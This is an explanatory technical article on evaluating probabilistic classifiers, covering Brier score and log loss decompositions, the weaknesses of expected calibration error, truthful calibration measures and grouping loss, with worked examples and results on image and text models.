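The intermediate formula in the derivation has two terms, which machine-learning papers call calibration loss and refinement loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to a 1963 paper by Sanders, ten years before Murphy's. Refinement loss is uncertainty minus resolution, so it is 0.25 for Forecaster 1 and 0.09 for the other three.

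Berta and colleagues prove that refinement loss is the lowest score anyone can reach by applying a function to the stated probabilities. Calibration loss is then exactly what the best recalibration would save. (They use this to argue that training should aim at refinement first.)

*Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) illustrates the split with two models and eight cases. Both models give 0.9 to the same four cases, three of which are positive. For the other four, two of which are positive, one model gives 0.3 and the other 0.4. The models sort the cases into the same groups, so both have a refinement loss of 0.4375. Their calibration losses are 0.0625 and 0.0325, for totals of 0.50 and 0.47. These numbers are twice what the formula above gives, because Kull and Flach sum the squared errors for both classes, as Brier originally did.

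The split isn't special to the Brier score. DeGroot and Fienberg had derived one for any proper score with two outcomes, and Bröcker extended it to any finite number. Write s(p, q) for the expected penalty when the forecast is p and the true distribution is q. The entropy e(q) = s(q, q) is the penalty that remains when the forecast is right, and the divergence d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q) is the extra penalty for stating p instead. Among cases with the same forecast S, outcomes follow the distribution C, so the expected penalty there is s(S, C) = d(S, C) + e(C). Averaging gives

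Expected score = E[d(S, C)] + E[e(C)]
= E[d(S, C)] − E[d(π, C)] + e(π)

The last line follows because s(π, C) is linear in C, so its average is e(π). For two outcomes, the ingredients are as follows.

| Rule | Divergence d(p, q) | Entropy e(q) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) |
| Log loss | q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) | −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) |

For log loss, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the entropy is Shannon entropy. The four forecasters have log losses of 0.693, 0.325, 0.551 and 2.083, so they rank in the same order as under the Brier score. Forecaster 3's log loss of 0.551 is its calibration term (0.226) minus its resolution (0.368) plus the uncertainty (0.693).

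Log loss penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who stated 1 for type A and 0 for type B would have a Brier score of 0.10, almost as good as Forecaster 2's, but an infinite log loss, because 100 of those forecasts would be wrong. Under either rule, the two forecasters have the same refinement loss, so their scores differ only in the calibration term.

Kull and Flach split refinement loss further into grouping loss and irreducible loss. Grouping loss comes from giving the same probability to cases with different true probabilities. Irreducible loss remains even when a forecaster states the true probability for every case.

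Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, work with a family of penalties called Bregman divergences. Each one starts from a strictly convex function φ and measures how far φ at one point lies above the tangent drawn at another:

d_φ(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y)

With φ(x) = x², this is (x − y)², the Brier score. With φ(x) = x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x), it is log loss. Applied to outcomes and forecasts, their decomposition is

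E[d_φ(Y, S)] = (E[φ(Y)] − E[φ(C)]) + E[d_φ(C, S)]

The bracket is refinement loss, which they call the "sharpness gap", and the last term is calibration loss. They also found that, among versions of ECE that raise the gaps to a whole-number power before averaging, only the squared version can appear as that last term. The usual ECE averages absolute gaps, so it isn't the calibration part of any score in this family. Subtracting a model's ECE from its Brier score therefore doesn't give its refinement loss.

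### Resolution, refinement and sharpness

The names of these quantities are inconsistent. Murphy's resolution is the variance of C, and higher is better. Berta and colleagues call the same quantity sharpness, and Bröcker mentions in a footnote that others do too. For refinement loss and for Chidambaram and Ge's sharpness gap, lower is better. On a fixed set of cases, resolution and refinement loss add up to the uncertainty, so they rank forecasters identically.

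Weather forecasters often use "sharpness" in another sense, to mean how far the forecasts spread out, regardless of the outcomes. If we measure this by the variance of S, Forecasters 2 and 4 both have a sharpness of 0.16, while Forecaster 3 has a sharpness of 0.01. For a calibrated forecaster, S equals C, so sharpness equals resolution. For any other forecaster, sharpness is a poor measure of skill, because the forecaster can increase it by making up extreme probabilities.

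DeGroot and Fienberg's "more refined" relation orders forecasters without assigning them numbers. Bröcker proved that if one calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another, its resolution is at least as high under every strictly proper score. When neither is more refined, he thought it plausible that their ranking would depend on the score chosen. A small example shows that it can. Suppose a rival of Forecaster 2, also calibrated, uses different evidence about the same 1,000 cases. The rival states a probability of 1 for 300 cases and 0 for another 300, and is right every time. For the remaining 400, half of which are positive, the rival states 0.5.

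| | Brier score | Log loss | Resolution (Brier) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 2 | 0.09 | 0.325 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Rival | 0.10 | 0.277 | 0.15 | 0.92 |

Forecaster 2 has the better Brier score, but the rival has the better log loss, which rewards correct certainty more than the Brier score does.

Resolution also depends on what we compare the forecaster with. Siegert applied the decomposition to 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperature, using a score that extends the Brier score to continuous quantities. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 kelvin compared with the long-run distribution of temperatures. But temperatures had a clear trend, so a simple forecast based on the previous summer accounted for nearly half of this apparent skill. Compared with that forecast, the resolution was only 0.043 kelvin.

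### Why resolution and AUROC can disagree

The rival in the table has a higher AUROC than Forecaster 2 but a lower resolution. The two measures can rank calibrated forecasters differently because they depend on different averages. If S and S′ are the probabilities a calibrated forecaster gives to two random cases, then at a given base rate AUROC depends only on the average absolute difference, E|S − S′|. Resolution is half the average squared difference, E[(S − S′)²] / 2. The average absolute difference is 0.42 for the rival and 0.40 for Forecaster 2, but the average squared difference is 0.30 for the rival and 0.32 for Forecaster 2.

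Resolution and AUROC can differ more in how they rank forecasters when the forecasters are miscalibrated, because resolution ignores the order of the stated probabilities. Forecasters 2 and 4 both have a resolution of 0.16, but their AUROCs are 0.9 and 0.1. Some decompositions do account for order. Dimitriadis and Gneiting (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recalibrate with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing function of the stated probability. For Forecaster 4, the best such function is 0.5 everywhere, so its discrimination component is 0 instead of 0.16 and its miscalibration component is 0.48 instead of 0.64. The Brier score is still 0.73. Forecaster 4 therefore has discrimination only if we allow a correction that swaps its two probabilities.

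The Brier score and AUROC have to agree in one situation, when every model's scores are evenly spaced, as they are when a model converts ranks into probabilities. Only the order can vary in that case, and *Threshold Choice Methods* shows that the two measures are then linearly related.

Neither measure necessarily reflects the decisions someone has to make. The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold at which a person might act. In an example from *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026), a lender approves only applicants with more than a 90% chance of repaying, so most of the score comes from thresholds the lender never uses. AUROC doesn't solve this problem, and the same paper shows it can favour the wrong model for a lender.

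### What the bins leave out

Murphy assumed that forecasters use a limited set of probabilities, as Gruber and Buettner (2022) point out in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*. But for neural networks, people usually put each bin's mean stated probability and observed frequency into Murphy's formula. The three terms then usually don't add up to the Brier score.

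Siegert explains the mismatch by pointing out that the formula is now decomposing the wrong forecasts. It gives the exact Brier score of someone who states the bin's mean for every case in the bin. The difference between that score and the real one comes from variation inside the bins, and Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, work it out:

remainder = (mean variance of S within bins) − 2 × (mean covariance of S and Y within bins)

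The variance raises the score, because spread in the forecasts makes them less accurate if it is only noise. The covariance lowers the score if higher forecasts in a bin go with more events. For example, if we put all 1,000 cases in one bin, every forecaster in the running example has a mean stated probability of 0.5 and an observed frequency of 0.5. The three terms are then 0, 0 and 0.25 for all of them, so their scores differ only in the remainder.

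| Forecaster | Sum of the three terms | Variance within the bin | Covariance within the bin | Remainder | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.16 | +0.48 | 0.73 |

The same effect appears in real data with less extreme bins. Stephenson and colleagues scored 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than that. The within-bin terms were substantial with five bins or fewer and shrank as the bins got narrower. Stephenson and colleagues warn that these terms could remain substantial with more bins when forecasts are fewer or less skilful.

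It isn't obvious which term the remainder belongs in. Stephenson and colleagues add it to resolution because recalibration can't easily remove it. Siegert's method of comparing scores adds it to the calibration term. For Forecaster 4 in a single bin, Stephenson's method gives a calibration term of 0 and a resolution of −0.48. Siegert's gives 0.48 and 0, which seems more sensible for a forecaster whose numbers are the wrong way round. For Forecaster 2, however, Siegert's method gives a negative calibration term, −0.16. He takes a negative value to mean that recalibration made the forecasts worse and that we should use the original ones. Doing so gives the correct values, a calibration term of 0 and a resolution of 0.16.

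### What a single Brier score hides

Forecaster 3's Brier score is 0.18, and 0.09 of that comes from poor calibration, which replacing two stated probabilities would fix. A calibrated forecaster who stated about 0.765 for half of the cases and 0.235 for the other half would get the same score, but adjusting those probabilities would not help because none of the loss comes from calibration. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) conclude in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that such a forecaster needs better inputs or a model score that retains more of the information in the input.

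Changes in the Brier score are just as ambiguous. Turning Forecaster 3 into Forecaster 2 halves the score without improving discrimination. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) points out more generally that applying a strictly increasing function to the forecasts can raise the Brier score, lower it or leave it unchanged, but never changes AUROC.

The Brier score also depends on the base rate. If an event happens in 1% of cases, a forecaster who always states 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.0099, far lower than Forecaster 2's, without distinguishing any case from any other. People often correct for this with the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the Brier score divided by the uncertainty. It is 0 for Forecaster 1, 0.64 for Forecaster 2 and 0.28 for Forecaster 3. But the skill score still combines calibration and resolution in one number.

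When the Brier score applies to a model's confidence in its own answers, even the uncertainty term differs between models. The base rate is then the model's accuracy, a, so the uncertainty is a(1 − a), which is zero for a model that is always wrong. Chidambaram and Ge show how misleading this can be with a model that chooses among 1,000 classes, always picks a wrong one and states a confidence of 0.002. The Brier score of its confidence is 0.000004, which looks almost perfect, but the Brier score of its full set of probabilities is about 1. They recommend reporting the full score alongside the calibration term from the same scoring rule. That term is hard to estimate for a thousand classes at once, so they use the calibration term for the top answer, which is never larger. Subtracting it from the full score gives an upper bound on the refinement loss.

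## How an uninformative model gets a calibration error of zero

Forecaster 1 gets a calibration error of 0 by predicting the base rate for every case, and this works on any problem. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated without using any information about them.

A model that predicts the overall frequency of every class for every input even satisfies joint calibration, the strictest notion of calibration for several classes. Gopalan and Hu point out that this model is well calibrated by every measure in their survey, so calibration alone is trivial to achieve. Chidambaram and Ge prove that every fully calibrated model scores at least as well as this constant model under any score in the Bregman family, which includes the Brier score and log loss.

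Some miscalibrated forecasters are better too. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain with one who is nearly always certain and right, but who occasionally says 49% when the chance is 51%, or the reverse. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but people who act on the second forecaster's predictions can expect to do at least as well, whatever they have to decide. Forecaster 3 is at least as useful as Forecaster 1 in the same sense. Suppose someone acts whenever the forecast exceeds some threshold. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 lead to different actions only if the threshold lies between them. The true probability of 0.9 is then above the threshold, so 0.6 leads to the better action. The same argument applies in reverse to 0.4.

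### Replacing every confidence by the accuracy

A model that always predicts the base rates is easy to catch if a paper also reports its accuracy. With 1,000 equally common classes, it would be right 0.1% of the time. But the usual binned calibration error uses only the confidence in the top answer, so we can keep a model's answers and give them all the same confidence. In what Chidambaram and Ge call mean replacement recalibration, that confidence is the model's accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy doesn't change, and the true calibration error is zero if the held-out estimate is exact.

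The model in the earlier example answered 1,000 questions, got 770 right and had an ECE of 0.06. Replacing its confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 with 0.77 lowers the ECE to 0, and the model still gets 770 right. But the 500 most confident answers were right 88% of the time and the 200 least confident only 60%, and the new confidences no longer separate them. If every original confidence equals its bin's mean, the change lowers the AUROC for right answers from 0.67 to 0.5 and raises the Brier score of the confidences from 0.168 to 0.177.

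Chidambaram and Ge tried this on the most downloaded vision transformer (a type of image classifier) in timm, a public library of pretrained models. They split the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, into 10,000 images for fitting the recalibration methods and 40,000 for testing, and computed ECE with 15 bins. They compared mean replacement with three standard methods, isotonic regression, temperature scaling and histogram binning. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin.

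| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss × 100 | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 24.13 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

Mean replacement has the worst Brier score in the table, and its log loss is more than twice that of the untouched network. Histogram binning and isotonic regression have infinite log loss because they can assign the correct class zero probability. Anyone who saw only accuracy and ECE would still choose mean replacement, since no other method is more accurate and its ECE is less than a tenth of temperature scaling's. Chidambaram and Ge found similar results for several other popular models.

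Better calibration measures also give mean replacement a low error. Chidambaram and Ge computed ACE, which bins differently, and SmoothECE, which smooths instead of binning, and mean replacement scored 0.18 on both. Because it gives every image the same confidence, both measures reduce to the gap between that confidence and the accuracy on the test images. So the network's accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points between the 10,000 images and the 40,000. For samples of these sizes, chance alone produces a difference of about 0.3 points on average.

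The log loss exaggerates the damage somewhat. Mean replacement supplies a probability only for the top answer, so Chidambaram and Ge divided the remainder equally among the other 999 classes. The accuracy then determines the log loss almost exactly:

−0.8514 × ln 0.8514 − 0.1486 × ln(0.1486 / 999) ≈ 1.447

About 1.03 of this log loss (0.1486 × ln 999) comes from dividing the remaining probability equally among the other classes, not from the constant confidence. A version that kept the network's own ranking of those classes could have a much lower log loss. Chidambaram and Ge mention that someone could set the other probabilities more cleverly, which would make the trick harder to notice.

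AUROC and a histogram can also reveal a constant confidence, since its AUROC for right answers is 0.5 and a histogram of the confidences would show a single bar. Chidambaram and Ge propose a reliability diagram that shows the loss directly. They draw a band around the curve, and the band's width at each confidence is the model's average score there minus the part due to miscalibration. The diagram also shows the distribution of confidences. In their diagram for the vision transformer, mean replacement has one confidence and a very wide band.

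### Papers that report only ECE and accuracy

Mean replacement would matter little if papers routinely reported a proper score, but Chidambaram and Ge list several papers, each with at least 100 citations, that reported none or left it to an appendix. Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper, which started much of the work on neural network calibration, discusses only ECE in its main text and puts log loss in the appendix. A large reassessment by Minderer and colleagues (2021) mostly compares ECE with accuracy. Thulasidasan and colleagues (2019) studied mixup, a method that trains networks on blends of two examples, and reported only accuracy, ECE and a related measure of overconfidence. Two papers on combining several models, by Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Wen and colleagues (2021), reported only accuracy, ECE and variants of ECE. Two early studies of language models reported only accuracy and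 ECE.

Chidambaram and Ge say explicitly that they are not questioning the advances in these papers, many of which later work has confirmed. None of the papers used mean replacement, and a method can lower ECE without flattening the confidences, as temperature scaling did here. But a reader who has only the accuracy and the ECE can't tell whether a method lowered ECE by flattening the confidences. Chidambaram and Ge want new work to always report a proper score alongside the calibration error.

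### When the constant forecaster beats the truth

In the whole population, Forecasters 1 and 2 both have a calibration error of 0. On a finite test set, the constant forecaster can have the lower error. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with T cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. One forecaster always states 0.5, and another states each case's true probability. Suppose we compute ECE without bins, by comparing each stated probability with the observed frequency among the cases given exactly that probability.

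The constant forecaster's error is the difference between 0.5 and the share of cases in which the event happened, and this difference shrinks like 1/√T. The truthful forecaster almost certainly never states the same number twice, so each observed frequency is 0 or 1. Every gap between a forecast and its observed frequency is therefore at least 1/3, however large T is. With 1,000 cases, the expected errors are about 0.013 for the constant forecaster and 0.48 for the truthful one. A miscalibrated forecaster who always stated 0.6 would get only about 0.10.

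Binning reduces this penalty on varied forecasts but doesn't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, note that with m bins the truthful forecaster's error is still larger by a factor of roughly √m. Suppose the outcomes in the running example are random, instead of exactly 450 and 50 events in the two groups of 500 cases. Forecaster 2 then has an expected ECE of about 0.011, and Forecaster 1 has about 0.008.

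If we replace all of a forecaster's stated probabilities with their average, the new ECE is the absolute difference between that average and the observed frequency. As shown earlier, this difference never exceeds the original ECE, so the replacement never makes ECE worse, whatever the outcomes are. Hartline and colleagues prove the same for versions of ECE that raise the gaps to a power, and for two measures that don't use bins, smooth calibration error and distance to calibration.

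A calibration measure is truthful if its expected value on a random sample is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. Haghtalab and colleagues introduced this requirement in 2024 for sequential forecasts, which *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) also studies. The requirement resembles properness, but it applies to a measure computed on a whole set of forecasts. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a doctor who estimates the risk that tumours are malignant. If a hospital judges the doctor by an untruthful measure, the doctor can look better calibrated by reporting numbers he or she doesn't believe.

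### A calibration measure that truth minimises

Hartline and colleagues then construct a truthful measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error. It draws a boundary b at random between 0 and 1 and puts the cases with stated probabilities below b in one bin and the rest in the other. In each bin, it adds up the differences between stated probability and outcome and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by T² and averages over all possible boundaries:

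ATB = E_b[ (Σ_{s<b} (s − y))² + (Σ_{s≥b} (s − y))² ] / T²

This looks much like a squared version of ECE with two bins, but, importantly, it doesn't divide each squared total by the number of cases in the bin. If a forecaster states the true probabilities q, the total in any bin has mean zero, and its expected square is its variance, the sum of q(1 − q) over the cases in the bin. Variances of independent outcomes add, so the two bins together always give the sum over all T cases, wherever the boundary falls. Pooling the cases therefore no longer lowers the expected value of the measure, as it does with the usual division by bin size, where every extra bin adds its own noise.

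For any stated probabilities, Hartline and colleagues show that

E[ATB] = (ATB with q in place of the outcomes) + Σ q(1 − q) / T²

The forecaster can't affect the second term. The first term is never negative, and it is zero when the forecaster states the true probability. The example has two cases, with true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The table compares always stating 0.5 with stating the true probabilities, and also gives the ECE computed without bins.

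| Event happens in | Probability | ECE, constant | ECE, truth | ATB, constant | ATB, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither case | 3/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.203 |
| Both cases | 3/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.203 |
| Only the likelier case | 9/16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Only the less likely case | 1/16 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Expected value | | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The constant forecaster's ECE is half the other forecaster's, but the two tie on the two-bin measure. They can tie because the two true probabilities here average exactly 0.5. Hartline and colleagues prove that when the cases are a random sample, only the true probabilities minimise the two-bin measure.

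Now draw T cases at random from the population of the running example. For a calibrated forecaster, the expected two-bin error is E[S(1 − S)] / T, which is the Brier score divided by T. Forecaster 1 gets 0.5 × 0.5 / T = 0.25/T, and Forecaster 2 gets 0.9 × 0.1 / T = 0.09/T. The measure therefore puts them in the right order. (If the sample contained exactly half of each type, both would get 0.09/T.) The other two forecasters are miscalibrated, which adds a term that doesn't shrink:

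E[ATB] = Brier / T + (1 − 1/T) × B

Here B is the two-bin error in the whole population. For Forecaster 3, the boundary falls between 0.4 and 0.6 with probability 0.2. When it does, each bin holds half the population with an average gap of 0.3, so B = 0.2 × 2 × (0.5 × 0.3)² = 0.009. The same calculation for Forecaster 4 gives 0.256.

| Forecaster | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
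| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0090 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0261 | 0.0107 | 0.0092 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.3034 | 0.2607 | 0.2565 | 0.256 |

The difference between Forecasters 1 and 2 is 0.16/T, which shrinks toward zero as the test set grows. Forecaster 1's result varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.35/T, more than twice the difference. Because this noise shrinks at the same rate, a bigger test set doesn't make the difference easier to detect. Forecaster 3 does worse than Forecaster 1 once there are more than eight cases, even though it separates the two types perfectly well. A truthful calibration measure removes the reward for hiding information, but it still doesn't measure discrimination.

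Hartline and colleagues require two things of a calibration measure besides truthfulness. Its value must go to zero for every calibrated forecaster as the sample grows, and it must not go to zero for a miscalibrated one. Forecaster 1 is calibrated, so every measure that meets the first requirement must eventually give it zero. The Brier score is truthful and gives the two forecasters different scores, 0.25 and 0.09, but it fails the first requirement because its value for Forecaster 1 does not go to zero.

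### Truthful errors for several classes

Lu and colleagues extend the idea to several classes and connect it to refinement. Under a truthful measure, a calibrated forecaster never has a larger expected error on a random sample than a less refined calibrated forecaster. The constant forecaster is the least refined, so its expected error is never lower than that of another calibrated forecaster.

Confidence in the top answer needs an extra correction, because the model's output also determines which answer is scored. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and certainly doesn't show a toad, and a model has learned these probabilities. For this single picture, answering "cat" with confidence 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.25. Answering "toad" with confidence just over one third gives only about 0.11, because the answer is certainly wrong and the confidence is fairly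 close to zero. Lu and colleagues fix this by adding the error rate divided by the number of cases, which raises the score for "cat" to 0.75 and the score for "toad" to about 1.11.

They tested the corrected measure on temperature-scaled checkpoints from 40 training runs of a small image classifier on the 100-class data set CIFAR-100. With the usual confidence-based error, the relationship between calibration and accuracy reversed when they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000. With the truthful versions, more accurate checkpoints had lower errors regardless of the number of bins.

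That stability is useful, but it isn't evidence about calibration. For a nearly calibrated model, the truthful error is close to a proper score divided by the number of cases, so it ranks models mostly by predictive quality. Someone who wants that ranking can compute the Brier score directly. Lu and colleagues limit their result to nearly calibrated models and warn that it may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

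### What ECE was meant to measure

It would be unfair to conclude from all this that ECE is a broken measure. Forecaster 1 really is calibrated, and a calibration error of 0 is the correct answer to the question ECE asks. The same is true of the vision transformer after mean replacement: it states about 85% confidence and is right about 85% of the time. A measure that gave either of them a large error would be measuring something else. (The preference for constant forecasters on small samples is a real defect, but it concerns how we estimate calibration error from data, not what the error means.)

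There are also good reasons to want calibration on its own. Chidambaram and Ge see part of ECE's appeal in its directly targeting the calibration condition, whereas achieving the best possible proper score requires the true probabilities, which is more than calibration demands. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recalibrating groups of networks, similarly distinguishes calibration, which can stop a model from being overconfident or underconfident on average, from the harder task of getting the uncertainty right for different inputs.

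ECE measures whether a forecaster's probabilities need correcting, not how informative they are. Forecaster 1's probabilities need no correction, as its ECE of 0 shows. Forecaster 3's do, as its ECE of 0.3 shows, but it is still the better forecaster to consult.

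## Different true probabilities behind the same stated probability

Forecaster 1 is calibrated at 0.5 only because its errors cancel. Its forecast is 0.4 too low for every type A case and 0.4 too high for every type B case. In the cancer example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, the stated 0.6 is likewise 0.4 away from every patient's true risk, which is either 1.0 or 0.2. A reliability diagram can't show these errors because it plots only the group's average.

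### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures how much the true probability Q varies among cases with the same stated probability S. For the Brier score it is an ordinary variance:

grouping loss = E[(C − Q)²] = E[Var(Q | S)]

For the patients given 0.6, the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. Forecaster 1 happens to have the same grouping loss, since 0.9 and 0.1 are also 0.4 from their average.

Grouping loss is one part of refinement loss, E[C(1 − C)], which is what remains of the Brier score after perfect recalibration. Since C is the average of Q in each group,

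E[Q(1 − Q) | S] = C − E[Q² | S] = C(1 − C) − Var(Q | S)

Rearranging this and averaging over all groups splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

These are calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss.

| Forecaster | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
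| 3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Forecasters 3 and 4 have no grouping loss because they never give the two types the same number. Their forecasts are wrong, but each one still identifies the type. Resolution and grouping loss always add up to the variance of Q, which is 0.16 here, so grouping loss is the resolution that a forecaster fails to get from the input.

The Brier score alone doesn't separate grouping loss from irreducible loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 might output the true probabilities for a noisy problem, or bad probabilities for a problem with almost no noise. The classifier is worth improving only in the second case.

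Log loss splits in the same way. Forecaster 1's log loss of 0.693 consists of 0.368 grouping loss and 0.325 irreducible loss. For log loss, the grouping loss is the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | S), which is the information about the outcome that the input contains but the stated probability does not.

Irreducible loss is the loss that no classifier using the same input can remove. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add a fourth term for information outside the input. Suppose a new test splits type A into equal halves with probabilities of 1 and 0.8, and type B into equal halves with probabilities of 0.2 and 0. The irreducible loss of 0.09 then divides into 0.01 that using the test could remove and 0.08 that would remain.

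### Calibrated, accurate and wrong about every case

Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can still give the wrong probability for every case. The numbers below illustrate their argument with four equally large groups of cases.

| Stated probability | True probability | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.55 | Event |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Event |
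| 0.2 | 0.40 | No event |
| 0.2 | 0 | No event |

The true probabilities average 0.7 in the first two rows and 0.2 in the last two, so the classifier is calibrated. Its accuracy is 75%, the highest possible for any classifier with the same input, because S and Q are always on the same side of one half. S still differs from Q in every row. Accuracy depends only on which side of one half a probability falls, so many values of Q are consistent with the same accuracy.

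The errors matter once someone uses a different threshold. A person who acts on stated probabilities above 0.6 would act on every case given 0.7, although half of those cases have a true probability of only 0.55. Neither moving the threshold nor recalibrating can separate that half from the rest, because both use only the stated probability.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also describe how this could happen in a neural network. The last layer of a two-class network typically computes a weighted sum of features and turns it into a probability. Inputs with the same weighted sum get the same probability, even if they differ in other ways. If the event is more common than stated for some of these inputs and less common for others, and the differences average out to zero, the network remains calibrated.

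### Estimating the variance of something nobody observes

We can't observe Q, so we can't compute its variance directly. But the average of Q over a region of the input space is the frequency of the event there, which we can estimate from a test set. Suppose the event happens in 70% of the cases given 0.7, but in 60% of those cases in one half of the input space and 80% in the other. Then Q varies within the group, and its variance is at least 0.1² = 0.01.

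By the law of total variance, the variance of Q in a group is the variance between regions plus the average variance within them. The within-region variance is unknown but never negative, so the between-region variance is a lower bound on grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues turn this bound into an estimator.

1. Sort the test cases into bins by stated probability, usually 15 of equal width.
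2. Within each bin, use half of the cases to divide the input space into regions. A decision tree picks the splits that best separate events from non-events. For neural networks, the tree works on the features that enter the last layer.
3. Use the other half to compute the frequency of the event in each region and its variance across regions. A tree can always find some split that looks good on its own data, which is why fresh cases are necessary.
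4. Subtract the variance that sampling noise would produce.
5. Subtract the variance that comes from binning.

For step 4, let a bin hold n cases, of which n_j are in region j, and let μ_j and c be the observed frequencies in the region and the whole bin. The corrected variance is

Σ_j (n_j / n)(μ_j − c)² − [ Σ_j (n_j / n) × μ_j(1 − μ_j) / (n_j − 1) − c(1 − c) / (n − 1) ]

With 30 cases in each of the two regions above, the first sum is 0.0100 and the bracket is 0.0033, which leaves 0.0067. We would expect chance to produce a third of the apparent variance.

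Step 5 is necessary because a bin pools cases with different stated probabilities. If we put all of Forecaster 2's cases in one bin, the variance of Q within it is 0.16, so Forecaster 2 seems to have as much grouping loss as Forecaster 1, even though its stated probabilities separate those cases. The correction estimates C as a smooth function of S and subtracts the variance of C within each bin, which is also 0.16 here. With 15 equal-width bins and a calibrated classifier, the correction is at most about 0.001.

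In simulations with a known grouping loss, the corrected estimate came close to the true value when the regions were small, while the uncorrected one was far too high. But each region needs at least two cases for the noise correction. Since the estimate is a lower bound, a large value shows that a model has grouping loss, but a value near zero may only mean that the tree missed the relevant differences.

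### Image and text classifiers

In 2022, Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the estimator to 15 vision models, many of them in both a small and a large version. All were trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested the models on new photographs of the same kind, on ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur and snow, and on ImageNet-R, which shows the objects as paintings, toys, tattoos or origami. The event being predicted was that the model's top answer was right.

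They also tested BART, a language model, on judging whether a question belonged to a given topic. It was trained on five of ten topics and tested separately on those five and on the other five.

| Model and test data | Accuracy (%) | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (lower bound) | The same after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-1K | 84.1 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large, mixed corruptions | 40.1 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
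| ConvNeXt Large, snow | 43.8 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-R | 34.8 | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet-R | 12.6 | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| BART, seen topics | 88.2 | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, unseen topics | 71.1 | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

There was little or no detectable grouping loss on data like the training data. Some ImageNet-1K estimates were slightly negative, which can happen because the corrections are also estimates. On unfamiliar data, the grouping loss was often substantial. A grouping loss of 0.055 means that among images with the same confidence, the true chance of a right answer has a standard deviation of at least 0.23.

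The snow result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on calibration error. The network looked well calibrated, since its calibration loss of 0.002 corresponds to a typical gap of only about 0.045 between confidence and accuracy. But the true probabilities behind each confidence had a standard deviation of at least 0.17.

The regions seemed to reflect how realistic the images were and the kind of rendition. On ImageNet-R, models did better than average on sketches and worse on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos. Mixing many corruptions gave less grouping loss than snow alone, perhaps because the differences from one corruption cancel those from another.

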